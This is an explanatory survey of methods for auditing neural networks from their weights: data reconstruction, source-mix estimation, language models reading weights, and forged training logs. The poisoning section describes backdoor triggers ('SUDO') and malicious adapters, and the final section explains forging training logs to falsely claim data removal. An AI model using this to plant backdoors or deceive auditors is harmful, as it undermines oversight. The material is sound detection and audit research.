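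To recover the images, Haim and colleagues treated the weights as known and the images and their $\lambda_i$ as unknown. They started with twice as many random-noise images as the training set contained and assigned each of the two labels to half of them. They then calculated the right-hand side of the equation, compared it with the real weights, and adjusted every pixel and every $\lambda_i$ to reduce the difference. Penalties discouraged negative values of $\lambda_i$ and pixel values outside the normal range.

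Each weight provides one equation, so a network with more weights than unknown pixel values may contain enough information to recover its training images. One network trained on 500 small colour photos had about 4.07 million weights, and the photos contained 1.54 million pixel values. 5,000 photos would have contained 15.4 million, too many for the equations to determine. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reports that, for 100 examples, reconstructions improve as the network gets wider, which is consistent with this count because wider networks have more weights.

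### Small networks and small datasets

Haim and colleagues trained networks on 10 to 1,000 images, either handwritten digits or photos of animals and vehicles. They recovered dozens of the originals from networks trained on 500 images, slightly noisy but easy to recognise. The good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the theory predicts. Recovery was harder with larger training sets.

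The theory applies to networks with a restricted design and a training loss close to zero. To approximate these conditions, the researchers made a million passes through the data and started with unusually small weights in the first layer. But ten thousand passes gave reconstructions of similar quality, and the method still worked on a network that broke the design rules. With ordinary starting weights, however, the reconstructions were worse, even for training sets of 10 and 50 images. Convolutional networks proved harder, and the researchers left them for later work. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), other researchers have since extended the method to more than two classes and to networks built on top of an already trained one, but only for up to a few thousand examples and mostly with simple networks.

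The method also produces many reconstructions that are only noise. Haim and colleagues picked out the good ones by comparing them with the real training images, which an outside auditor does not have.

The images on the margin may also misrepresent the dataset. If a network relies on the hospital tag, it will tend to give high scores to ill patients' scans that have the tag, so these scans will lie away from the margin. Those without the tag are harder to classify and more likely to be on the margin. The recovered scans could then show the tag less often than the training set did, and an auditor would underestimate the link between the tag and illness.

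### Judging a network by its recovered images

Mehmanchi, Nouri and Sabokrou (2023), in *Revealing Model Biases*, used the same method to judge whether a network had learned the intended concept or a shortcut. They reasoned that recovered images should show the features the network uses, so if the animals and vehicles are visible, the network has probably learned about them.

They tested this by adding a small square to 100 training photos, black for vehicles and white for animals. In the easiest version, the square was always in the top left corner. In two harder versions, its position varied among three or five places for each class. They trained a network on each version and used a standard image similarity score to measure how closely the ten best reconstructions matched the original photos.

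The network with the easiest shortcut had the lowest accuracy on normal test photos, and its reconstructions barely showed the animals and vehicles. Reconstructions from the two networks with harder shortcuts showed recognisable objects, and both networks had higher test accuracy than one trained without squares. Mehmanchi and colleagues suggest that shortcuts that are hard to detect may improve learning, but with only 100 training photos the difference could easily be chance.

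The similarity score can also be misleading. On photos of food and animals, the network with five square positions per class scored 0.698 and the one without squares scored 0.680, although the network without squares was slightly more accurate on test photos. The researchers suspect that the squares raised the score because they were easy to reconstruct. On handwritten digits, a network with 89.8% test accuracy scored only 0.186, because its reconstructions showed the digits well but the background badly.

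Calculating the score requires the training images, so the analysis is weight-assisted. Someone who has those images could look for the squares directly. The reconstructions might still help show whether the network relies on the squares, but poor reconstructions are weak evidence of a shortcut because a large training set or ordinary starting weights can also cause them. Mehmanchi and colleagues suggest that, instead of calculating the score, a person could judge the reconstructions by eye without the originals.

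### When the equation has other solutions

A dataset that solves the equation exactly may still not be the real training data. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that, without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many other datasets can solve the equation equally well. If the training images leave some direction unused, such as a pixel that is black in every image, some of these datasets are arbitrarily far from the real one.

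Their proof merges and splits examples. Suppose two scans of ill patients activate the same neurons and have equal values of $\lambda$, but only one has the hospital tag. Replacing them with their average, which has a half-strength tag, and giving it twice the $\lambda$ leaves the sum in the equation unchanged. A scan with a faint tag can also be split into two scans, one with a full tag and one without. The equation therefore doesn't determine how many scans had the tag.

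Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 artificial data points that all lay at distance 1 from the origin, then started searches for these points at various distances from the origin. All the searches satisfied the equation about equally well, but those that started at the wrong distance ended further from the real points. They also shifted the pixel values of training photos without adjusting the search to match. After a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions showed only vague features of a few of the photos, and after a shift of 5 they showed nothing recognisable.

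Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved their reconstructions, while Refael and colleagues conclude that it makes networks harder to attack. The results probably differ because Haim and colleagues used prior knowledge to restrict pixel values to the right range, while the later result is about searches without that restriction. An auditor of an image classifier normally knows the range, so complete failure is less likely. Averaging is a more relevant concern, since many of the failed reconstructions looked like averages of several training images. If every scan in an average had the tag, the tag would still be visible, but an auditor could not use the average to count patients or check labels.

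*Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied when the equation has only one solution. For a two-layer network whose neurons output their weighted sums unchanged, the equation determines only a weighted total of the training examples. If each neuron squares its sum, the equation determines how pairs of inputs vary together, but not the individual examples. If each neuron raises its sum to a third or higher power, the equation almost always determines the examples on the margin exactly.

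The proof of this last result needs a very wide network, with at least $d(d+1)/2$ neurons for third powers and $d$ inputs. A photo in the experiments by Haim and colleagues has 3,072 pixel values, which gives about 4.7 million neurons, compared with 1,000 per layer in most of their networks. A narrower network might also work, since Shen and colleagues only prove that this width is enough. Most image classifiers instead use standard neurons, which pass on their weighted sum unchanged while active, and this is why merging and splitting work.

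### Choosing documents that match a weight difference

Training images can be recovered by changing each pixel in small steps. This doesn't work for text, because words can't be changed by small amounts. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin et al., 2025) therefore selects existing documents from a large collection of public text instead of generating new ones. The method also requires the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

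First, the fine-tuned model labels every document in the collection, for example as sport or business. For each labelled document, the method calculates how one training step on it would change the starting model's weights. It then builds up a set of documents whose combined step points from the starting weights towards the fine-tuned ones. It repeats this from several points on the straight line between the two sets of weights, because a document's effect can change during training. To save computation, it uses only the last layer's weights.

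Choosing documents as a set is important. When Morris and colleagues took the documents with the best individual matches, many were similar to each other, and a model trained on them classified news articles with 48% accuracy, worse than a model trained on randomly selected documents.

In the main experiments, a fresh copy of GPT-2 was trained on 1,000 passages selected from a set of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The table shows its accuracy on three tasks. The fine-tuned model labelled the random passages too.

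| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Original training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, 4 classes (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopaedia topics, 14 classes (DBpedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, 2 classes (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

Selection clearly helped, although the models stayed well behind the original on two of the tasks. Morris and colleagues also tested two Llama models they had fine-tuned to predict text, and selected documents again did much better than random ones. For the smaller model, however, choosing documents by how predictable they were worked almost as well as the new method, with a prediction score of 2.63 against 2.61 (lower is better).

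### Useful data and original data

The selected passages are a poor guide to what the original data contained, which is what an auditor needs to know. Morris and colleagues measured how far passages were in meaning from the real news articles. The distance was 1.11 for random passages, 1.07 for selected ones, and 0.685 when they used real training articles instead. Selection closed only about a tenth of the gap in similarity, although it closed nearly two thirds of the gap in accuracy.

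Very different texts can change a model's weights in similar ways. For example, a Wikipedia passage about a football club and a newspaper report of a match, both labelled "sport", may push the last layer's weights in almost the same direction. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) points out that all the examples of a class train the model towards the same answer, so their gradients add up along a few directions. A handful of artificial examples can therefore closely reproduce the gradient of the whole set.

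The labels also carry much of the information. Random passages labelled by the fine-tuned model gave 65.6% accuracy on news topics, where guessing would give 25%. This part of the result comes from running the model, not from analysing its weights.

Morris and colleagues also varied the collection they selected from. For the news task, selecting from real AG News articles gave 81.8% accuracy, and selecting from Wikipedia gave 79.2%. An auditor who had only the Wikipedia passages could wrongly conclude that the developer had trained the model on an encyclopaedia. The passages also cannot show a peculiarity of the real data that the collection lacks, such as one newspaper's signature at the end of every sports report.

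The method is more useful if the collection may contain the real training documents. The selected texts became more similar to the real data as the share of real documents in the collection rose. An auditor could add documents that the developer is suspected of using and check whether the method favours them, but would have to compare them with similar documents that the developer could not have used.

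### Estimating the mix of sources

Some dataset biases can be detected without recovering any individual documents, because they concern how much of the data came from each group or source. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, uses a three-step method to estimate these shares for fine-tuning data.

1. It creates 15 intermediate models by mixing the starting and fine-tuned weights in different proportions. These stand in for the versions that existed during training, which developers rarely publish.
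2. It takes sample texts from each category and calculates how far a training step on each would move every intermediate model towards the fine-tuned weights. It then averages the results for each category.
3. It converts these averages into shares that add up to 100%, using either a fixed formula or a small neural network trained on models with known shares.

As an example of the second step, suppose the remaining change to two weights is (3, 4), which has length 5. A step on a sports article would change the weights by (0.6, 0.8), and one on a business article by (0.8, −0.6). The sports article moves the model towards the fine-tuned weights by (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4) / 5 = 1, and the business article by (0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4) / 5 = 0. If most sports and business articles behave like these two, sport probably had the larger share of the training data.

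Huang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on 5,000 texts at a time, with 40 different mixtures from each of four datasets. The table shows the mean absolute error, the average difference between an estimated share and the true one, so 0.1 means ten percentage points. *Membership inference* is an older way to guess whether individual texts were in the training data. Here the guess is based on how much better the model predicts each text after fine-tuning. The rows for WARP show the best of three ways of mixing the weights, so they slightly overstate its accuracy.

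| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

Huang and colleagues' abstract on the conference website gives slightly higher errors for the best version, 0.048 and 0.117. The estimates for BERT are good enough to reveal a large imbalance, but those for GPT-2 are only about a third better than assuming equal shares.

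The trained network did better with artificial intermediate models than with real ones saved during training, for which its errors were 0.074 and 0.121. Huang and colleagues suggest that the real path is noisier than a straight line. The advantage of artificial models is convenient for auditors, who usually have only the two end points.

The experiments were easier than a real audit in some ways. The categories were the datasets' own labels, such as news topics or star ratings, rather than sources such as books, code and websites. A label's share of the data probably leaves an especially clear trace, as it does in the lengths of a classifier's last-layer vectors. Huang and colleagues also had 2,500 labelled texts from the same dataset as the training data, and the trained version of their method learned from 32 other fine-tuned models. The method is weight-assisted, since it has to run the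 intermediate models on the sample texts. The researchers have not yet tested it on large language models, which usually go through several stages of fine-tuning.

With good enough estimates, an auditor could find that a developer had fine-tuned a model mostly on five-star reviews, or that one dialect made up 5% of the data instead of a promised 25%. But an error of five percentage points would hide the difference between a 1% share and none. The auditor also has to choose the categories, and because the estimated shares always add up to 100%, if the auditor left out a source, WARP would attribute its share to the others.

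Shares also don't show flaws within a category, such as wrong labels, or how often two properties occur together. In the hospital tag example, half of the 100 scans come from ill patients and half have the tag, so both shares look balanced. The problem appears only if the auditor divides the scans into four categories: 45 ill with the tag, 5 ill without it, 5 healthy with it and 45 healthy without it. The auditor would already have to suspect the tag to choose those categories.

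## Language models that read weights as text

Many ways of analysing weights work only if the auditor already suspects a particular flaw. A general-purpose language model might avoid this problem, because the auditor can give it a network's weights as text and ask an open question about them.

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology claimed in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that GPT-6 Astra can answer such questions. OpenAI had released Astra, a large language model, two months earlier, and they used it without further training. They call reading and writing weights in this way *weight-space programming*. Several other groups soon tested the claim.

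### Weights alone, code and test runs

Astra received very different kinds of help across the experiments. The table lists the experiments in which it had to understand an existing network. The results are from the post, as reported in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026).

| Task | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the games that four small networks play | Weights | 4 of 4 |
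| Name the shapes that three small image generators draw | Weights | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car into a ramp and stalls | Weights | Success in all 1,024 test runs |
| Name the language of three small language models' training text | Weights and Python | 6 of 6 attempts |
| Pick the flattering one of two language models | Weights and Python | 0 of 4 attempts |
| Pick the flattering one of two language models | Weights, Python and runs on prompts of its own | 3 of 3 pairs |
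| Repair a language model that gets stuck in loops | Weights, Python and 50 rounds of practice problems | Maths score up from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Only the first three tasks used the weights alone. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites Matthew Honnibal, who objects that the phrase "natively reading weights" is used for all of these set-ups. Most of the results are also based on one to four attempts.

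When a model can test its edits, a successful repair is weak evidence that its diagnosis was right, as the repair of the looping model shows. Astra traced the loops to one pattern that two layers add to the activations, and removed it. Kundu gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1% with entirely different edits, all at the looping model's output. One of them, making the model choose its words more randomly, brought the score to about 21% on its own. Another critic, Curtis Pyke, notes that Astra's repair stopped the loops without making the model better at mathematics, and that the gain shrinks sharply if the model samples its words in other ways.

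### Shuffled weights

A reader can also answer correctly by guessing. The games are well known, and a reader that always answers "Pac-Man" will be right for one of the four networks. Because the question is open-ended, nobody knows in advance how often guessing succeeds.

To estimate how much the reader relies on the arrangement of the weights, the researchers randomly shuffle the numbers within each weight matrix and ask the same question again. The prompt, the size of the network and the numbers themselves stay the same, but the numbers no longer belong to the right connections. If the reader names the game correctly as often as before, it was not using the arrangement of the weights.

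Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, used this control when they repeated the game test. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each examined the four networks three times and were right all 12 times. Both models' accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled.

The shuffled-weights control is most useful when a model's accuracy is mediocre. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, named the right game or shape in 39% of cases (11 of 28) on real weights and 29% (4 of 14) on shuffled ones. It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of the eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B named the right game in 38% of cases (50 of 132) on real weights, but only 15% (17 of 116) on shuffled ones. Qwen was probably getting some information from the weights, but there is little evidence that DeepSeek was.

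### Game boards in the first layer

The successful models mostly read the first layer. All the game networks take a 10 by 10 board as input, with a separate copy for each kind of object, such as the player's piece, rewards and obstacles. The prompt names these kinds, so each first-layer weight belongs to a known square and a known kind of object, just as the weight on the hospital tag belongs to a named feature.

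Training changes the weights for the squares that a game uses. In Breakout, the player's paddle moves only along the bottom row, so the weights for a paddle anywhere else keep their small starting values, as an unused token's vector does without weight decay. The pattern is visible in the length of the vector of 32 weights leaving each input. If all 32 weights are still around 0.05, the length is about 0.28, and if training has moved them to around 0.5, it is about 2.8.

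A heat map of these lengths shows the paddle's row in Breakout and the corridors of the maze in Pac-Man. The blogger Sean Goedecke produced such maps with a few lines of code, as part of an argument that language models are not superhuman at reading weights. The patterns do come from the training data, but people can see them too.

To find out whether Astra reads anything else, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment, two of which they had invented. Astra examined each network three times and always recovered the layout. It found the nine holes of Whac-A-Mole and named that game every time. But it wrongly inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them, when the player has to hit them with a separate action.

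In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra described the moving hazards and the target on the bottom row, but it did not identify the ship as the source of the hazards and called the game Frogger all three times. It worked out a hidden rule in only one run, on a game whose player never leaves the middle row. The "up" and "down" actions still had strong weights, so Astra inferred that they must fire shots.

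An earlier Whac-A-Mole network had trained for only a hundredth as long and used six of the nine holes. Astra found those six but mistook the game for a treasure hunt. The weights showed how much of the game the network had learned, but Astra could not have recognised that three holes were missing without knowing that the game had nine.

### Permuted labels

Shuffling tests whether a reader uses the weights, but not whether it can identify what the outputs mean. Ahmed (2026) used a different control for this in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. The study gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers as text, about 125,000 weights per network, without tools, class names or the dataset's name.

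Some of the classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, a popular set of small photos in ten classes. In the dataset's usual order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Claude noticed that the last layer separates these two groups and named the dataset with at least 90% confidence. But a language model that recognises CIFAR-10 can name all ten outputs from memory, without finding anything in the network that responds to cats or ships.

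Ahmed therefore renumbered the outputs of one classifier so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network still computes the same ten scores with the same accuracy. A reader who traces the computation from pixels to outputs should find the vehicles at their new positions, while one who relies on memory will use the old order. Claude found the new groups correctly but misinterpreted all nine pairs of classes that it tried to interpret. For example, it identified the car and truck outputs as deer and horse.

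The shuffled-weights control is less informative, because shuffling destroys the structure any reader would need. Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence, and did not notice the shuffling. Ahmed ran each control only once, and following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be impossible for any reader. Even so, the renumbering result is hard to explain unless the class names came from memory.

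Claude made similar mistakes with classifiers trained on less familiar data. It mistook a classifier of handwritten Japanese characters for a digit classifier, and three classifiers of fast-food photos for CIFAR-10 classifiers. It was also 70% confident that a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy had been trained on photos of animals. Claude correctly found that one of this classifier's features responds to dark green and favours output 4, but concluded that output 4 means "frog", when it stands for trees.

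Kundu found the same reliance on familiar answers. Claude examined the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters, and one on English. It answered "English" in all 15 runs, which was right only for the English model, but every time it also correctly identified the part of the network that copies earlier text. In 47 of 56 runs on networks for simple control problems, it named the standard problem whose input and output counts matched the network's. In the original post, Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts, but the two studies used different networks, so the results don't show which model reads weights better.

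### Clues to the training procedure

Claude was more reliable about how training had gone than about what the training data contained. Two of Ahmed's networks had stopped after only three updates, and Claude worked this out from running averages stored in the model's file. These averages start at 1, and each update replaces a tenth of the old value with a tenth of a new measurement. If the new measurements are close to zero, the value after three updates is

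$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

which is about what the file contained. Claude also noticed that the fast-food classifiers, which had only 2,400 training photos, looked lightly trained. Kundu included ten untrained networks as a control, and Claude recognised all of them as untrained.

A general-purpose model found these training faults from weights alone, without having seen labelled examples. But the calculation of the number of updates depends on the default settings of a popular software library, so it would be wrong if a developer had changed them.

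Claude's reasoning about the Japanese characters was cleverer but less reliable. Although the prompt described the images as colour, Claude argued that they were grey. In a grey image the red, green and blue inputs are identical, so training changes their weights by identical amounts, and the differences between the weights can never exceed those between their random starting values. The library's default settings limit those differences to 0.385, and the largest differences in two networks were 0.367 and 0.345. The conclusion was right, but two of the fast-food classifiers also stayed below the limit (0.383 and 0.382), and their photos were in colour. Grey images should produce small differences, but these can equally come from short training.

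### Picking out a poisoned language model

Goworek and colleagues trained small language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of them to write gibberish whenever the word "SUDO" appears in angle brackets. The researchers gave Astra the weights of one clean and one poisoned model as text files, told it that one was poisoned, and asked which. Astra could read and write files but not run code.

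In a harder version, Astra compared two adapters for a language model with 0.8 billion weights. One gave the model a harmless persona, such as explaining everything as if to a child, and the other a malicious one, such as always lying. In a further test, the bad adapter contained a backdoor that made the model insert malicious links or refuse to help. The table shows how often each reader chose correctly, excluding Qwen's unfinished runs.

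| What the reader had to find | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Adapter with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 13 and 17 of 32 (two settings) | No better than chance |

Guessing would be right half the time. It would get ten out of ten about once in a thousand tries and 23 or more out of 32 about once in a hundred. It would get seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time, so a score of seven out of ten is compatible with guessing.

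These odds assume that each run was a separate guess, but the runs shared the same few models. If Astra follows a fixed rule, such as choosing whichever model has the more irregular weights, it will give the same answer about the same pair every time, whether or not that answer is correct. The ten correct answers are therefore weak evidence of how often it would be right about other poisoned models.

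Astra's reasons are better evidence, because they show what it had found. In every run on the model poisoned throughout training, it noted that a few special tokens had trained vectors, while in the clean model the same vectors still looked freshly initialised. Land and Bartolo used this kind of trace to find under-trained tokens, and a simple program could probably have found it here too. The trained vectors were a real sign of something unusual in the training data, but Astra concluded that these tokens were the trigger. More likely they were part of the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the entire vocabulary.

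For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly pointed to the output weights of the end-of-text token and concluded, again wrongly, that the model had learned to stop early. Neither reader found a trigger or described the harmful behaviour in any of these tests. Unlike Astra, a real auditor would also not have a clean model for comparison or know that exactly one of the two models was bad.

The study was a three-day project, and Claude and Astra wrote most of its code, which nobody has independently reviewed.

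### Faults in networks for brain and heart recordings

Medical networks are a harder test than networks that take a game board as input. In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026), at the Swiss university EPFL, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They started with networks that classify EEG recordings of brain activity and have only 2,730 weights each. Each network had learned one of three tasks, such as telling whether a person's eyes are open. The language model read the weights without any tools and picked the network's task from six options, so guessing would be right 17% of the time.

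None of the three language models could reliably identify the task an EEG network had been trained on. With the weights and the names of the electrodes, Claude was right in 22% of 18 runs, GLM in 33% and DeepSeek in none. GLM's score is not good evidence that it could read the task from the weights, because its answers also matched a real task 29% of the time on control networks, which had random weights or had been trained on shuffled labels. Claude usually recognised the public dataset from the electrode layout and then chose that dataset's best-known task. The EEG networks were only moderately accurate, with balanced accuracy between 68% and 83%, so the traces of the task in their weights may also have been weak.

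The researchers then planted faults in working networks. In one they multiplied a filter's weights by 20, and in another they added 3 to an output constant. Claude and DeepSeek found and reversed both faults from the weights alone, recovering 94% to 100% of the lost accuracy. Values this far out of range would also stand out in a list of the largest weights.

Two other faults left every weight looking normal. One swapped the two outputs, and the other swapped the left and right electrodes in every filter. Without test runs, none of the models could repair these faults. With 30 test scores as feedback, Claude restored full accuracy and DeepSeek almost did, but no model named the cause in more than 17% of its runs. The models had found edits that raised the score and happened to cancel the fault.

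Lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain the failure. In a later experiment, Claude wrote a network from scratch to distinguish left from right fist movements and correctly used signals from the opposite side of the brain. Claude could in principle have used that knowledge to detect the mirrored electrodes, but only by tracing how the existing weights combined the signals.

The best result concerns a flaw much like the hospital tag. Varam and colleagues trained larger networks, with about 941,000 weights, to recognise heart attacks in ECG recordings. They added an artefact to 98% of the training recordings from heart-attack patients and 2% of the others. The artefact was mains hum, a calibration pulse or the effect of a filter that removes fine detail. The networks did badly at a simulated second hospital, where half of all recordings had the artefact regardless of diagnosis.

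Claude and GLM named the artefact in all three cases, and DeepSeek in two. Claude placed the start, midpoint and end of the filter's cut-off at 21, 25 and 29 hertz, close to the true values of 20, 25 and 30. None of the models reported an artefact in a control network that had none. Claude also edited the weights so that adding or removing the artefact changed at most 2% of the heart-attack predictions, compared with 75% to 91% before the edit. The repaired networks scored 0.84–0.86 on the ranking measure from the pneumonia study, up from 0.67–0.69.

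In this weight-assisted analysis, the models had Python, recordings from the second hospital, labels for 500 of them and 30 test runs, as well as the weights. Varam and colleagues also told them in the prompt that the network did worse at that hospital, above all on heart attacks, and that the network should not rely on anything that doesn't come from the heart. The researchers did not test models that could run the network without seeing its weights, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed. Each result comes from a single run. Once the cause was known, ordinary retraining repaired the networks slightly better.

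### Calculating with the weights

A language model can be allowed to calculate with the weights but not run the network, which is a middle ground between reading the weights as text and testing the network. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) has 42 tasks, ten of which apply this rule. In these ten, the language model must, for example, identify what a small network was trained to control, or work out from the difference in weights what fine-tuning taught a model. The software monitors the calculations and does not score any run that appears to pass activations through successive layers. It also reorders neurons so that positions memorised from published models do not help.

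| Model | Average score on reading tasks (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.928 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.744 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.671 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.656 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.470 |

The scores are lower bounds, because suspicious runs count as zero until a person reviews them, and nobody had done so by publication. They are much better than the EEG results, and access to code is probably one reason. Another is that the designers generally kept to tasks with a known solution. The benchmark measures whether a model can carry out an analysis that is known to work, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw that may have left no readable trace. The Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, on a separate group of tasks where they had to decide whether a network lacks a skill or has it but cannot use it.

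Code helps most with networks that are simple inside. Astra wrote the weights of a Breakout network directly, without training, and only 815 of the 20,486 are nonzero. Goworek and colleagues asked Claude and Astra to translate the network into an ordinary program. The models could analyse the weights with Python but were not allowed to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. They also revealed a limitation of the network's strategy, which ignores the bricks. Trained networks use nearly all of their weights, and neither model has been shown to be able to translate one.

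The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda considers Astra surprisingly capable of older kinds of interpretability research, but sees nothing "spooky" in the results. In the original post, for example, Astra used a method that researchers had published in 2021, multiplying weight matrices together, to find the parts of a language model that copy earlier text. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, likewise thinks Astra probably has these abilities only because it learned from earlier experiments by people. If Nanda and Barez are right, language models could save auditors a lot of routine work, but would have the same limits as the methods they have learned.

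### Larger networks and trained readers

Weights get harder to read as networks grow. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. Astra and Claude Fable both correctly described the workings of Oksanen's own 253-weight network for steering a tractor, after the prompt explained what its inputs and outputs mean. Size is not the only factor, since Astra could name the games of networks with about 17,000 weights, whose layout is easy to see, while Claude failed on EEG networks with 2,730.

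Printing weights as text also takes many tokens. Kundu measured 4.63 tokens per weight at three decimal places, and 2.63 with a more compact format. At the first rate, the poisoned models with 190 million weights would fill about 880 million tokens. Qwen's longest runs on them took in about 10 million tokens, enough for roughly 1% of the weights without repeats. A reader of such a model has to choose which weights to read, and will miss a fault in the rest.

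One could instead train a language model to read weights, as researchers have done for weight differences. *Weight Oracles*, the study of networks with about 2,000 weights, takes this approach. According to Ahmed, its models learn in stages and leave calculations that involve no weights to ordinary code. They could simulate small transformers they had not seen with up to 99% accuracy. Simulating a network is a stricter test of reading than naming its dataset, because a model can't succeed by giving a familiar answer. An auditor would still need to determine whether the computation is flawed.

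iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* describes two problems with training such a reader for larger models. The first is that the weights don't fit in the reader's input. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights and can take in 131,072 tokens at a time. Even if each token position held 4,096 weights instead of a piece of text, the input would hold less than 7% of the weights of a model the same size.

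The other problem is the lack of training examples. A language model that reads weights has to learn from networks whose workings are already known, and nobody fully understands a large trained model. The notes suggest training networks to follow a known flow chart and teaching the reader to recover the chart from the weights. A reader trained this way might not work on networks that learned from ordinary data, since Astra succeeded with its own sparse Breakout network but had trouble with trained ones.

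## What weights alone cannot establish

A better reader might avoid many of the mistakes that Claude and Astra made. But some questions about a model cannot be answered from its weights, because different training histories can produce the same weights or because the answer depends on facts about the world. Other answers are in the weights, but nobody has a reliable way to find them.

### Different data, same weights

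Suppose the hospital-tag classifier has two features, the tag and a lung shadow, plus its constant. All three weights are zero, so every scan gets a probability of 0.5. The next update uses two scans, both from ill patients. The table shows two possible batches and the average change to each weight, as a multiple of the learning rate.

| First scan | Second scan | Push on tag | Push on shadow | Push on constant |
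|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag only | Shadow only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Tag and shadow | Neither | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The tag and the shadow never appear together in one batch and always do in the other, but training on either batch produces the same weights. If training stopped here, no analysis of the weights could show which scans the developer had used. After this update, the four scans no longer all have the same probability, so the same swap would not work again. Disguising a longer training run would require a new substitute batch for each step.

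Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, studied whether a company could, in practice, falsely claim to have removed someone's data from a model. When a person asks for removal, the company should retrain without their data, but it could instead keep the model and present a false training log. The log lists the saved weights, or checkpoints, and the batch of data used between each checkpoint and the next. A checker recomputes each step and accepts it if the result is close enough to the next checkpoint. Replacing the batches while keeping the checkpoints is called *forging*.

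Forging gets easier with larger batches because their average gradients vary less. If the gradients of single examples have a total variance of $\sigma^2$, the average over $b$ examples is at least $\epsilon$ away from the mean with a probability of at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\epsilon^2}$$

With a variance of 1 and batches of 1,000, a batch has at most a 10% chance of lying more than 0.1 from the mean. Two unrelated batches therefore have at least an 81% chance of both lying within 0.1 of the mean, and so within 0.2 of each other. Thudi and colleagues proved that, for training runs of limited length, the chance of a successful forgery approaches 100% as the batches grow. They also tested forgery on a network for handwritten digits. To remove one image from a batch of 1,000, they drew many random batches without it and kept the best match. The resulting weights were about a millionth away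 from the real ones.

The theorem matters less for finding dataset bias than it may seem, because it assumes that both datasets are random samples from the same population. It shows that weights can't prove that a particular patient's scan was used, but not that a balanced dataset could produce the same weights as a biased one. Thudi and colleagues cite a more worrying result from Shumailov and colleagues. An attacker can teach a model behaviour that is absent from the dataset just by choosing the order of the examples, so a bias in the weights does not prove a bias in the data.

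Later work suggests that a careful checker would catch most forgeries. Honestly repeating a training step can give slightly different weights, because graphics chips may add numbers in a different order each time. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that this difference was at most about a millionth at standard precision. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times larger than this difference. When the forger had to replace only one example, the error ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the difference.

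The gap was smaller with a less precise number format, and some single-example forgeries were about as close as honest repeats. A checker also needs to know what hardware the developer used, because a tolerance based on one chip can lead the checker to reject an honest log from another.

Suliman and colleagues also asked when a forgery can be exact. In a fully connected network, no two different examples with ordinary labels produce the same gradient. For batches, there are infinitely many exact substitutes if

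$$d\,b > d_1(d + b)$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs, $b$ the batch size and $d_1$ the number of neurons in the first hidden layer. For digit images with 784 pixels and a layer of 100 neurons, 115 images are enough. However, the substitutes may contain impossible pixel values, and the researchers suspect that finding valid ones is computationally infeasible. The two-scan example avoids this difficulty because its features are only ever present or absent and all the predictions are equal.

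Dixit, Hui and Saab (*The Measure of Deception*, 2025) proved that the inputs that imitate a given gradient occupy a tiny volume, which shrinks rapidly as the tolerance gets stricter. They argue that a forger would have to use unusual data, which a statistical test could detect. That is plausible, although a forger searches for such data deliberately instead of relying on chance.

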